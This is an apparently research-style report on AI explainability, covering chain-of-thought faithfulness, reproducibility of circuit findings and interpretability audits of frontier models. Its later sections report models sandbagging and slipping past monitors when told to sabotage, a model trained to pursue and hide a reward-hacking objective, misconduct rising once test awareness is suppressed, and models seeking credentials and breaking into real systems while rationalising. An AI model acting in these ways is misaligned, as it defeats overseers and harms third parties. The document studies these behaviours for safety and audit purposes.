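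Anthropic's researchers found both faithful and unfaithful reasoning in Claude. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the model's written steps were faithful, and features for the intermediate step, the square root of 64, were active. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. When they hinted at the answer, it sometimes worked backwards, writing steps that would lead to the hinted number. Someone reading only the text might find all of these equally convincing.

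*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) illustrates two other failures with the question of whether the product of the two smallest primes is greater than their sum. In one, the model writes that 2 + 3 = 23 but then compares 6 with 5 and gets the right answer, so it must have obtained the 5 in a way the text does not show. In the other, the model answers yes to any question about primes, whatever reasoning it writes. One remedy the paper proposes is to make sure that the written steps cause the answer. A researcher can test this by altering a step, letting the model continue and seeing whether the answer changes.

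In another common test, the researcher adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is (A). Suppose a model picks (A) on 10 questions out of 100 without the hint, and switches to (A) on 35 more with it. If its written reasoning mentions the professor in only 14 of those 35 cases, the other 21 explanations probably omit the real reason for the answer.

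Researchers disagree about whether this test still works. Anthropic has said in its system cards, the reports it publishes with its models, that it doesn't, because newer models no longer use the hints. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work on …*, a preliminary study from 2026, reaches the opposite conclusion. Either way, the test detects only when a model omits an influence that the researcher planted, so it would not have exposed the carried 1.

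Until recently, there was good reason to expect faithful reasoning on hard problems because models could not solve them without writing out the steps. Lindsey noted that this reason has become weaker with models such as Claude Mythos 5.2. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without …* (2026) reports a similar jump from GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, to GPT-6 Astra on questions that require several facts in sequence.

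*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that, without written reasoning, Astra succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people roughly 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 8 minutes to an hour, because nearly all the test tasks were too easy for the model. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes for mathematics alone. Using data up to April 2026, the same project had predicted that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

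These results show that a model can do a lot of work that it doesn't write down, but not that what it does write is false. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra in September, has more direct evidence about what the text leaves out. Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform without being caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's monitors when told to carry out sabotage.

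Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and takes this to mean that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also found Astra better behaved than Sol overall. These tests measured monitorability, or whether someone reading the text can catch misconduct. A chain of thought could reveal misconduct even if it misdescribes how the model did its arithmetic. It could also describe every calculation correctly but omit a fact the monitor needs.

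### Must an explanation be true of the mechanism?

Haiku's account of its sum is clear, and it leads to the right answer. One argument that it still explains nothing runs as follows:

1. To explain why a system did something is to identify what produced the behaviour.
2. An internal process produced the network's output.
3. An account that misdescribes this process does not identify what produced the output.
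4. Such an account therefore does not explain the output.

Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI) traces the first premise to the new mechanists, a school of philosophers of science. They hold that scientists often explain a phenomenon by finding the parts responsible for it, what each does and how they are organised. Two of them, Bechtel and Abrahamsen, call this "explaining why by explaining how".

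Rabiza's most persuasive example comes from the image model InceptionV1, where Cammarata and colleagues studied a group of units that detect curves. They worked out how earlier layers build up to these units, then set the weights of a blank network by hand to follow that account. The handmade curve detectors responded to test images much as the trained ones did. A network built to follow Haiku's account of how it did its sum would also output 95, but its internal activity would not match Haiku's.

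One objection is that the first premise does not require an account of the internal process. On the philosopher James Woodward's view of causation, x causes y if intervening on x changes y. If changing the applicant's debts changes the bank's decision, her debts caused the refusal, whatever happened inside the network. An accurate list of factors therefore identifies something that produced the outcome. But this doesn't make Haiku's account correct, because Haiku's computation didn't include a carried 1 that could be changed.

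Another objection is that every explanation simplifies, so a strict reading of the third premise would rule out all of them. Rabiza accepts that explanations have to stop somewhere, and that where they stop depends on practical considerations and people's interests. He calls deliberately incomplete accounts "mechanism sketches", a term he takes from Piccinini and Craver. A reasonable way to tell a sketch from a falsehood is to check whether interventions turn out as the simplified account predicts. For example, "the network measures financial strain" leaves out almost everything about the units involved, but it passes this test if altering that measure changes the predicted risk in the expected way.

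### Must the audience be able to follow it?

A second argument concerns the circuit report that the bank sent to the applicant:

1. The purpose of an explanation is to help someone understand.
2. People cannot gain understanding from an account they cannot follow.
3. The applicant cannot follow the circuit report.
4. The report is therefore not an explanation for her.

According to Rabiza, Tomsett and colleagues argued in 2018 that explainability should be judged relative to particular stakeholders or tasks. TS 6254 includes the same idea in its definition with the words "a given human audience".

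The argument supports only the conclusion that the report is no explanation *for her*. The research team did come to understand the network, just as a proof remains a proof when most people can't read it. The word "understand" is also a problem, because people can follow a false account and feel that they have understood. If real understanding requires truth, being easy to follow is not enough, and this argument has to be combined with the one about mechanisms. If it doesn't, Haiku's story about carrying the one counts as an excellent explanation even though it is false.

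A mechanism can be at least as easy to follow as a list of factors. Anthropic's researchers described to Haiku a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain, and asked which other symptom to check for. It suggested visual disturbances. The model's features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active, although the condition was not mentioned in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model's most likely suggestion became decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem. A doctor would probably learn more from being told that the model represented pre-eclampsia and chose a symptom of it than from a ranking of the symptoms in the prompt.

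If a good explanation has to satisfy both arguments, only one of the four examples clearly does:

| Explanation | Is it true of the mechanism? | Can the recipient follow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scorecard sent to the applicant | Yes | Yes |
| Circuit report sent to the applicant | Yes | No |
| Accurate list of factors sent to the applicant | It doesn't describe the mechanism | Yes |
| Haiku's account of its sum | No | Yes |

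Rabiza suggests that mechanistic explanations could meet both conditions because mechanisms have levels. Developers could work with the units and features, while end users receive a simplified description of the same mechanism. He acknowledges there is little evidence yet on how different audiences understand such explanations. Even the evaluation of LIME, a method meant to be simple, relied on computer science graduates.

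He also doubts how far the approach will scale. In a large network, each part's behaviour may depend so heavily on the others that nobody can usefully separate them, and researchers may have to settle for explaining small, local mechanisms. The applicant's one-page letter could then summarise a mechanism only for the parts of the bank's model that researchers understood.

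## Could a mechanistic finding be filed as evidence of conformity?

A refused applicant can't use a circuit report, but an assessor might be able to. The company that built the bank's credit model could include a study of the model's circuits in the technical documentation that the AI Act requires. The case for accepting such a study as evidence has four premises:

1. Annex IV requires a description of the system's general logic, and the algorithm a network has learned is part of that logic.
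2. The people who assess the documentation can follow a technical account.
3. A claim about a mechanism is causal, so an assessor can test it by intervening on the model.
4. Two competent analysts who studied the same model would file the same account.

### What a circuit would add to the file

Annex IV allows a circuit as evidence but doesn't require one, and guidance for assessors doesn't suggest one either. Buscemi and colleagues, who translated the Act's requirements into practical checks, list attribution, saliency maps and surrogate models (simple models that imitate a complex one) as ways to test explainability. None of these traces a model's internal computation. But they don't intend the list to be prescriptive or exhaustive, so an assessor using it would have no reason to reject a circuit.

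The premise about readers is also reasonable, because the audience in TS 6254's definition can be an auditor who knows how to read a patching experiment.

The best reason to want mechanistic evidence is that an assessor can test it. If a provider files SHAP scores from a model built to produce misleading ones, an assessor who repeats the calculation will get the same scores. If the provider instead claims that eleven units in the third layer compute financial strain, the assessor can suppress those units and see whether the risk estimates change as predicted.

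Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, propose building a system of governance on this advantage. They focus mainly on private governance, meaning outside audits, certification, insurance and the conditions buyers write into contracts. They argue that all of these need "verifiable causal evidence about model behavior", which methods that only shape or test a model's outputs struggle to supply.

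Under their proposal, developers would design models for inspection from the start. A model would have separable modules and "audit hooks" that keep unalterable logs linking each decision to the circuits behind it. A certifier could run standard interventions on every new version to confirm that a circuit behaved as before. An insurer could examine how robust the safety-critical circuits were, and a buyer could demand circuit-level records of high-stakes decisions.

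The proposal has not been tested in a trial audit. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that current tools don't scale to frontier models and that expertise may concentrate in well-resourced organisations. They also warn that "explanation theater", their term for compelling stories that fail under scrutiny, could give auditors false confidence. They suggest starting with pilot audits of medium-sized open models.

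They also acknowledge that one behaviour may have several valid mechanistic explanations. This would be a serious problem for their certifier, because a standard intervention is useful only if people agree on which circuit to intervene on.

### 15,840 ways to analyse one task

Mahale argues that an audit is worth commissioning because two auditors would reach the same conclusion. In August 2026, Mahale tested whether this is true of circuits, using GPT-2 small and the task with Mary and John.

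Anyone searching for a circuit has to choose a formula for scoring the connections between the model's parts, a method for replacing the activations that the search removes, altered sentences to supply the replacements, a measure of the circuit's performance, and a threshold for accepting it. Mahale took every option from published software. Seven scoring formulas, 22 combinations of replacement method and altered sentences, two versions of the prompts and five random samples of them gave 1,540 searches. Combining each search with four performance measures and three thresholds gave 18,480 settings.

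One of the seven formulas crashed the software every time, which left 15,840 settings. Of these, 7,561 each produced one circuit that met the threshold, and 8,279 produced none.

A short program then turned each circuit into a statement of the kind a provider might file. The statement gave the circuit's main location in the network (early, middle or late layers) and how widely it spread (sparse, moderate or distributed). Mahale used fixed code for this step because a language model might word the same finding differently each time.

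| Statement | Share of the 7,561 circuits |
|---|---|
| Early layers, distributed | 41.1 per cent |
| Late layers, sparse | 28.5 per cent |
| Late layers, moderate | 8.7 per cent |
| Six other statements | 21.7 per cent |

Two analysts who each picked one of these settings at random would file different statements 73.2 per cent of the time. The two most common statements locate the same behaviour at opposite ends of the network.

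### The flip rate and the filing criterion

Mahale calls this 73.2 per cent the flip rate, meaning the share of pairs whose findings differ. Suppose ten analysts study a model, and five report early layers, three late layers and two middle layers. Of the 45 possible pairs of analysts, 14 agree (ten on early layers, three on late layers and one on middle layers) and 31 differ, so the flip rate is 31/45, or 0.69.

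The general formula is

F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / [N(N − 1)],

where N is the number of analyses, n is the number that gave a particular statement, and the sum runs over all the statements. In the example, F = 1 − (20 + 6 + 2)/90 = 0.69.

A provider may file only the most common statement, and only if its share of all the analyses is at least 1 − α, where α is the disagreement the assessor will tolerate. Mahale considered tolerances of 5, 10 and 20 per cent. Even the loosest requires a share of 0.80, or eight of the ten analysts. The largest share in the example is 0.50, so the provider could not file the claim about early layers. In the real study, the largest share was 0.41.

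The statements meant for a person affected by a decision failed too. The simplest version had only two possible forms, and the more common one had a share of 0.73, but the statements still differed in 39.5 per cent of pairs.

The criterion is less demanding than it may sound. If the ten analysts had split 8 to 2, the majority statement would have passed even though 16 of the 45 pairs of analysts disagreed. The criterion also measures agreement rather than truth, so eight analysts who shared a faulty method could get a false statement accepted.

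Mahale's protocol also has a loophole. The provider declares which settings a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each, so the regulator does not have to decide which setting is correct. But a provider could raise the level of agreement by leaving out inconvenient settings, and the remaining settings would all still have citations.

### Where the disagreement comes from

A standards body might hope to solve the problem by prescribing one of the analyst's choices. Mahale calculated how much disagreement would remain:

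| What all analysts have in common | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Only the model, task and software | 73.2 per cent |
| The random sample of prompts | 73.1 per cent |
| The replacement method | 70.1 per cent |
| The performance measure | 59.4 per cent |
| The size of the circuit | 27.5 per cent |
| The size of the circuit, with size left out of the statement | 27.1 per cent |

Circuit size matters most, but it is a result of the analysis rather than a setting. The circuits had between 10 and 10,000 of the model's 32,491 connections, and a circuit with 10,000 will naturally look more "distributed" than one with 10.

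The 27 per cent is also an average over very different cases. At 5,000 connections every circuit gave the same statement, and the same was true at 10,000, but a circuit with nearly a third of the model's connections doesn't explain much. At the eight sizes from 10 to 2,000 connections, the flip rate ranged from 34 to 58 per cent. If 80 per cent of analysts give one statement, at least 64 per cent of pairs agree, so a flip rate above about 36 per cent means no statement reached 80 per cent. Seven of the eight smaller sizes therefore fail the loosest version of the criterion.

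The circuits do carry information. Mahale found a flip rate of 27.5 per cent for the real circuits, against 42.3 per cent for random sets of connections of the same size. When Mahale pooled all sizes, the real circuits looked less stable than the random sets (73.2 against 67.7 per cent). This was an artefact of size, because a large random set touches every head and layer and so can produce only one statement.

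### How far the result can be trusted

A careful analyst might never have filed some of the analyses behind the 73.2 per cent. About a third of the circuits had only 10 connections, and circuits this small got roughly half the sentences right. Comprehensiveness, one of the four performance measures, rejected only 13 of 3,960 candidates and accounted for more than half of the circuits that survived. A standard that set a minimum accuracy would exclude many of these circuits.

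The statements are also crude. The circuit that Wang and colleagues described works in several steps, from earlier to later layers. If one analyst's search picked up mostly the early steps and another's picked up mostly the final step, the first would report early layers and the second late layers. Their statements would contradict each other even if both had found parts of the same process.

The study also covers only one model and one task. Mahale has planned a smaller replication on Pythia-160m, a model from another family, and fixed in advance what would count as a refutation. Some evidence already suggests that unstable circuits also occur in models other than GPT-2 small. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that, across three tasks and three model architectures, small changes to the data or the search settings often produced substantially different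 circuits. It did not measure how such differences would affect a regulatory filing.

### When both analysts are right

Analysts can also disagree without anyone having made a mistake, because several explanations can be valid for the same network. Researchers call this problem non-identifiability. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Méloux and colleagues demonstrated it in 2025 with networks trained on logical functions, which were small enough for them to list every explanation that met the field's own criteria. They found several circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour without error, several interpretations of a single circuit, and several algorithms that matched the same network in causal tests. The number of valid explanations rose steeply with network size.

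For example, a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is on could compute this in more than one way. It might check that at least one input is on and that they are not both on, or it might check for the first input without the second, then for the second without the first. Both procedures give the same outputs, and an analyst may be able to match the parts of one network to either.

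Non-identifiability is a bigger problem for a scientist looking for the one true algorithm than for a provider. An assessor who wants to know whether suppressing certain units will stop a behaviour can accept either of two accounts that correctly predict the result. But the accounts may have different legal consequences. If one analyst finds that a credit model estimates whether an applicant is a newcomer to the country, and another explains the same scores without any such estimate, the assessor can't accept one account just because the provider prefers it.

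The way researchers test a circuit can also change their conclusion about it. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the test on which Wang and colleagues' circuit had scored 87 per cent, with small variations such as cutting single connections instead of whole heads, or replacing activations with ones from another sentence instead of an average. Some variations gave scores above 100 per cent, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Others gave scores below zero, meaning it favoured the wrong name.

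The score even depended on whether researchers averaged across sentences before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model favours the right name by 4 on one sentence and by 1 on another, while the circuit favours it by 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so averaging first gives a score of 100 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75 and 200 per cent, which average 137.5 per cent.

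Miller and colleagues argue that many of these choices have no correct answer because they help define the question. If an analyst replaces activations with zeros, the circuit has to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all. If the analyst uses average activations from similar sentences, the averages already lead the model to produce a name, and the circuit only has to select the right one. Two providers could therefore file different circuits and both be right.

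In the same paper, Miller and colleagues also studied two tiny models whose weights came from a program that a person had written, so the correct circuit was known. Three automatic search methods had failed to recover it fully in earlier work, but they recovered it perfectly once the searches and the reference circuit assumed the same kind of replacement. Prescribing a method can therefore bring analysts into agreement, at least on models far simpler than GPT-2 small.

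### Many circuits, one mechanism

Makou and colleagues offer a more hopeful explanation for the disagreement: circuits can look different and still do the same thing. They studied a copying task in five Pythia models, the largest with 1.4 billion weights. Given a sequence such as A B C D, some unrelated words, and then A B C again, the model has to continue with D. They varied how common the words were and ran three searches for each of five conditions in each model, which gave 75 circuits.

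The circuits overlapped little. In the largest model, 21 to 27 per cent of the connections appeared in all three searches under the same condition. Yet when the researchers tested a circuit from one search on the data from another, its accuracy hardly changed. In the four larger models, connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.

A test that never finds a difference would give the same result, so Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could find one. They trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In the six models that used different parts for the two rules, the tests detected the difference.

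If the same were true of Mahale's circuits, the flip rate would measure only which of many equivalent circuits an analyst happened to find. Mahale tested this by comparing which sentences each circuit got right. Two circuits agreed on about 60 per cent of sentences, roughly what chance would produce given how often each was right. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

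That conclusion is sound for the pool as a whole but weaker for the largest circuits. Those circuits agreed on up to 92 per cent of sentences because they were nearly always right, so a low kappa shows only that their few errors fell on different sentences.

The two studies are compatible because they varied different things. Makou and colleagues mainly used one search method, ACDC, which removes connections one by one and keeps those whose removal noticeably changes the output. Mahale varied the search method. The circuits also differed in quality. When Makou and colleagues tried a method from the family that Mahale relied on, its circuits got at most 15 per cent of answers right in the four larger models, compared with 88 to 96 per cent for ACDC circuits of the same size. This may not carry over to GPT-2 small, because the models and tasks were different, but part of the 73.2 per cent could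 come from weak search methods. Repeating Mahale's comparison with only high-performing circuits would show how much.

Makou's results also suggest that a provider should describe the method a model uses rather than list the connections in a circuit, since a second analyst would probably produce a different list. The attention heads known to find an earlier occurrence of the same words and copy what followed were concentrated in the part that the circuits shared. A second analyst would therefore be much more likely to agree that the model copies text this way than to reproduce the list.

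### What a standard would have to fix

Lan and colleagues want researchers themselves to develop auditing guidelines for mechanistic interpretability. They propose a public platform where people can post replications, criticism and negative results at any time, and where experts turn the practices that prove useful into guidelines. Auditors would also trace each claim to the experiments and assumptions it depends on.

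Their first examples are basic. Researchers should test an explanation on data they did not use to find it, report cases where it fails, run the same method on a random model to see whether it still produces a finding, and confirm correlations by intervening. Biologists have had a similar list since 2001 for microarray experiments, which measure the activity of many genes at once. It sets out the minimum researchers must report so that others can interpret and repeat their work.

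Lan and colleagues want these guidelines to stay minimal and open to revision, and they warn against treating them as a definitive checklist. This is sensible for a young science, but it complicates conformity assessment because a provider needs to know which requirements applied on the day it filed. A standard could cite a dated version of the guidelines, although that version might soon be out of date.

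To accept a mechanistic finding as evidence of conformity, a standard would have to specify what a claim must contain, including the behaviour, the model version and the range of inputs, and define when two accounts count as the same. Almost no accounts would pass a rule that compared lists of connections, and almost all would pass one that accepted any two accounts mentioning attention heads.

The standard would then have to prescribe the test, including the replacement method, the performance measure and a minimum score. The test should match the claim. Makou and colleagues found that researchers often test a circuit with every outgoing connection from each part it uses, including connections that the search had rejected. In the largest model, this raised the accuracy of one set of connections by 85 percentage points. A provider could therefore make a very incomplete circuit look excellent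 while reporting only accurate numbers.

A single search is also not enough, so Makou and colleagues recommend running several and keeping only the connections that most of them select. This takes a lot of computation. Their search for 75 circuits took about 736 GPU hours, for models much smaller than today's leading ones.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, describe a stricter form of repetition that comes with a mathematical guarantee. Their method deletes random examples from the dataset, searches for a circuit using the rest, and repeats this many times. It accepts a component only if more than a set share, τ, of the searches include it, and it gives no verdict on components that the searches neither include nor exclude consistently. If p is the probability of deleting each example, the verdicts it does give will hold, with a stated level of confidence, after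 anyone adds, removes or swaps up to

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p

examples, rounded down. With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.9, the formula gives 4.8, so the guarantee covers any four changes. On language tasks that included the one about Mary and John, the certified circuits had up to 80 per cent fewer connections than ordinary ones and were at least as accurate.

A standard could easily require a certificate like this, but the certificate would address only a small part of the disagreement Mahale found. It protects against changes to the examples, and giving all of Mahale's analysts the same sample of prompts barely lowered the flip rate. The choice of performance measure, which the certificate does not cover, mattered far more. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents search methods with other guarantees, such as agreement between a circuit and the full model across a continuous range of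 inputs. Its experiments used vision models.

A claim that a model lacks a mechanism would need more evidence than a claim that it has one. This matters because a regulator may care more about whether a credit model estimates where applicants come from than about how it measures financial strain. A provider can show that a mechanism exists by intervening on a specific part of the network, but showing that one is absent requires ruling out every place it could be, including backup parts like those in GPT-2 small. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) calls verifying the absence of dangerous mechanisms "largely unsolved", even for models whose weights are public. For now, a standard could reasonably accept circuits as support for a claim that a mechanism is present, but not as proof that one is absent.

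Finally, the standard would have to specify who does the analysis. Under internal control, no outsider has to repeat the provider's analysis before a credit model goes on sale. A provider that can choose among thousands of defensible settings could run many of them and file the most favorable result. Requiring it to report every setting it tried, including those that produced no circuit, would make this harder. A better safeguard would be to have a second team with access to the weights do the analysis without knowing the first team's answer, and to specify what the provider must file if the two teams disagree.

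## Mechanistic findings in audits of frontier models

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams, who were not told the objective, to find it. Anthropic has since used some of the same methods to examine models it was preparing to release and to investigate incidents in which its models attacked real companies.

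### Four teams look for a hidden objective

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that scores answers roughly as people would. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot can learn to exploit them instead of helping its users. Marks and colleagues first trained their model on invented documents about such mistakes, including a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of the mistakes. It also exploited others that appeared only in the documents, so it seemed to have learned a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models score highly. Further training taught it not to reveal this objective.

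Nobody told the four teams about the objective or the training. They had three days to look for worrying behaviour and explain it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send prompts and read the replies, did not.

Between them, the successful teams used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to draw revealing answers from the model, and searches of the training data. These methods can support one another. For example, an auditor might notice that a feature for flaws in reward models is active during an ordinary request for a recipe, then look for training documents that activate the same feature.

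The result is a good reason to give auditors more than chat access, but it doesn't isolate the value of looking inside the model, because the fourth team lacked both the weights and the training data, and either could have made the difference. The objective was also unusually easy to trace, since it came from a large set of documents on one subject. A fault that developed by accident might have no such source. Every team also examined a model that had a hidden objective, so the result doesn't show how often the same methods would wrongly flag a model without one.

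### Suppressing the idea of a test

Anthropic brought similar methods into its release process with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose *System Card* (September 2025) was the company's first to include tests from mechanistic interpretability. The tests addressed whether a model that refuses every dangerous request in testing would behave as well if it didn't recognise that it was being tested.

Sonnet 4.5 often wrote that it seemed to be in a test, and it rarely misbehaved in those responses. Discarding them and judging the model on the rest would work only if the model always mentioned its suspicion, so Anthropic's researchers looked for signs of suspicion in its activations. They compared an early version of the model with the final one on tests of misconduct. The features that strengthened most included those for fake or suspicious content, fictional content and machine-generated text.

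They then suppressed these features and others that might represent a test, 14 patterns in all. Four of the patterns came from pairs of short prompts. For one pair, the researchers recorded the activations at the end of a sentence about an AI "undergoing testing" and a sentence about an AI having a conversation, then subtracted the second set from the first. If h is the list of activations at some position in the text, v is the pattern and α is the strength of the intervention, the model continued its calculation with

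h′ = h − αv

in place of h. The researchers did this at every position.

The main experiment used 100 invented scenarios that tempt a model to do something wrong while working by itself, and the researchers also tried two other sets. The last column gives the highest rate of misconduct for any pattern.

| Scenarios | Responses that mentioned a test | Misconduct, unaltered model | Misconduct, pattern suppressed |
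|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations | Over 80 per cent | 0 | 8 to 9 per cent |
| Sabotage of research | 100 per cent | 0 | A few per cent |
| Financial crime | 10 per cent | 0 | 0 |

As a check, the researchers suppressed ten random features at the same strength. The model still did nothing wrong in the invented scenarios, so interference alone did not explain the misconduct. Without any interference, the older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11 per cent of the invented scenarios and over 40 per cent of the research ones. Anthropic concluded that recognising tests accounted for part, but not all, of Sonnet 4.5's better behaviour.

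Another experiment used longer exchanges in which a second AI played the auditor. In one exchange, Sonnet 4.5 had to run a mine whose waste was poisoning nearby villages. The unaltered model recognised that it was being tested and refused to take part. When researchers suppressed the feature for fake or suspicious content, the model went along with the scenario and described the harm to the villagers as a manageable trade-off.

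These experiments support the narrow mechanism claim that weakening certain patterns makes this model misbehave more often on these kinds of prompt. Anthropic didn't trace a circuit and acknowledged that it did not understand how recognising a test changes behaviour. It suspected that recognition reminds the model of its ethical principles. It found no evidence of strategic deception but warned that its experiments could not rule it out.

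The results depended heavily on the choice of pattern, much as they depended on the search settings in Mahale's study of circuits. Most patterns gave rates of zero or 1 to 5 per cent on the invented temptations. An analyst who picked one of the ineffective patterns could have accurately reported that suppressing the idea of a test made no difference. The researchers also tuned the strength by hand to get the largest effect that left the text coherent, and they couldn't rule out that some patterns mixed the idea of a test with something about ethics.

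Suppressing a feature can also change a model's behaviour even if that feature matters little in normal use. To check for this, researchers took 1,000 ordinary responses from an earlier version of the model and looked at those that didn't mention a test. The test-related features predicted which of these responses were misconduct better than chance, but only weakly. They therefore probably explain a small part of why the model behaves well sometimes and badly at other times.

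Anthropic recommended that white-box audits become a standard part of safety testing before release. The finding also affected how much Anthropic trusted ordinary tests. A month later, it explained in the Claude Haiku 4.5 system card (quoted in Willison, 2025) that it would not report full results from three families of extreme scenarios. Haiku 4.5 had often recognised the scenarios as tests, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real situations.

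### Mythos Preview

By April 2026, Anthropic was using interpretability for more than checking its tests. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected partners because of its hacking skills, describes using features to monitor training and investigate misbehaviour.

In one training episode, the model had to delete files, but a bug had left it without the deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active as the model considered this workaround. The solution was valid, and someone checking only the result might have approved it. Anthropic worried that rewarding such episodes could teach the model to ignore restrictions that it represented as morally binding. The company fixed some of the training problems it found this way, but never trained the model on the feature activations.

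Investigations of misbehaviour show that a feature's label can badly mislead an auditor. In one case, Mythos Preview searched for credentials it lacked while a feature for unsafe and risky code was active. Suppressing the feature made the model carry on with the task by ordinary means. Strengthening it also reduced the search for credentials, because the model stopped, called the task unsafe and refused. An auditor who tried only one of these interventions would conclude either that the feature causes the misconduct (from suppressing it) or that it prevents it (from strengthening it).

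Strengthening the emotion patterns for "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model more likely to take destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, apparently because it deliberated less first. Strengthening the patterns for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect. An auditor who hadn't run this experiment would have found a reading of "peaceful" reassuring.

Anthropic also used a tool similar to the natural language autoencoder to measure how often Mythos Preview recognised tests without mentioning it. Of the model's turns in simulated audits, 83.0 per cent had no sign of test awareness, 9.4 per cent were ambiguous and 7.6 per cent had some sign, usually an unspoken one. In a sample of the company's everyday coding work, the tool found unspoken awareness in only seven of about 2,700 turns, which suggests that it rarely gives false positives on ordinary tasks. But a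 second detector, built by comparing prompts, was noisy and agreed only weakly with the first, so the 7.6 per cent figure depends heavily on the tool used.

Suppressing three patterns related to testing and observation led to a moderate rise in misconduct. Most of the increase came from the model helping with harmful requests, and the effect on deception was small. The altered model still behaved better than the unaltered Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. This time the controls were patterns from harmless pairs of sentences, such as one about a train arriving and another about it leaving. Anthropic ran these experiments on an early version of Mythos Preview, so they don't give an exact rate of misconduct for the model its partners received.

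Researchers had little success using the model's internals to explain why training had made some kinds of misconduct more common. The effect of a feature often changed during training. They sometimes learned more by searching the training data for key phrases from the behaviour. An auditor with the weights but no training data could not have done that, which is another reason to be careful about crediting the weights alone for the three teams' success in 2025.

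Later cards also reported mechanistic findings. For Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two configurations of one model released in June 2026, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless actions to complete a user's task, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware these actions were transgressive. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, although this had only modest effects on its behaviour.

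### Investigating real break-ins

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

In July the company said, based on the models' written reasoning, that they seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. In September it withdrew the claim, saying it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about what Claude believed solely from what Claude said it believed.

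The clearest evidence came from testing the model's behaviour, not from examining its activations. During its incident, Mythos 5 received many signs that it was on the real internet. Anthropic showed each sign separately to other copies of the model, which judged 79 per cent of them to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly acknowledged such a sign in its reasoning for only about 1 per cent of its actions. The researchers then replayed parts of the incident with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model became more likely to write that its target might be real, but its actions hardly changed. It abandoned its original route only when it was told outright that it was dealing with a live system on the public internet.

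The researchers also looked for doubts that the model had not written down:

- One tool measures how closely activations resemble those that usually come before a given word. In sentences that described the environment as simulated, words such as "probably" and "perhaps" registered at 11.6 per cent of positions, compared with 8.2 per cent in a matched set.
- The natural language autoencoder gave a "this is real" signal for 44 of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 explicitly referred to a simulation, or 19 per cent.
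- When researchers interrupted the run to ask about possible harm, and the model answered that there was none, the same tool repeatedly described 103 of 2,430 answers as rationalisations, or 4 per cent.

Anthropic called these results "inconclusive on their own" and said they weakly suggested that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. It also gave an innocent explanation for the last result. A model that argues sincerely for continuing is building a justification for continuing, so the tool may have described only the text. The 19 per cent figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the tool would produce the same signal for a model that had no doubts.

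Researchers also investigated a second model, an internal research model, and asked it whether it would proceed if it knew its target was real. In 210 answers it said no but carried on anyway, and the autoencoder consistently detected rationalisation in ten of them. The autoencoder found no reliable signal in answers where the model stopped, but there may have been only 15 of these, because the model said no 225 times in total. At a rate of ten in 210, we would expect fewer than one signal in 15 answers, so finding none would be weak evidence that the tool detects something real.

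Anthropic still gives most weight to written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions, because researchers have the most experience with them. But the same kind of evidence led the company to its mistaken claim in July. The replay experiments don't rely on the model's account of itself, so they avoid this problem. They also don't require reading activations, though an outsider would need the original transcript and a way to restart the model from the middle of it.

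White-box testing before release had not predicted incidents this severe, and Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning. Its tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. According to a later version of the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic (2026) had rated the risk from misaligned behaviour as "very low" in June. In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating for catastrophic harm from such behaviour to "low", citing the incidents.

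### Related work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

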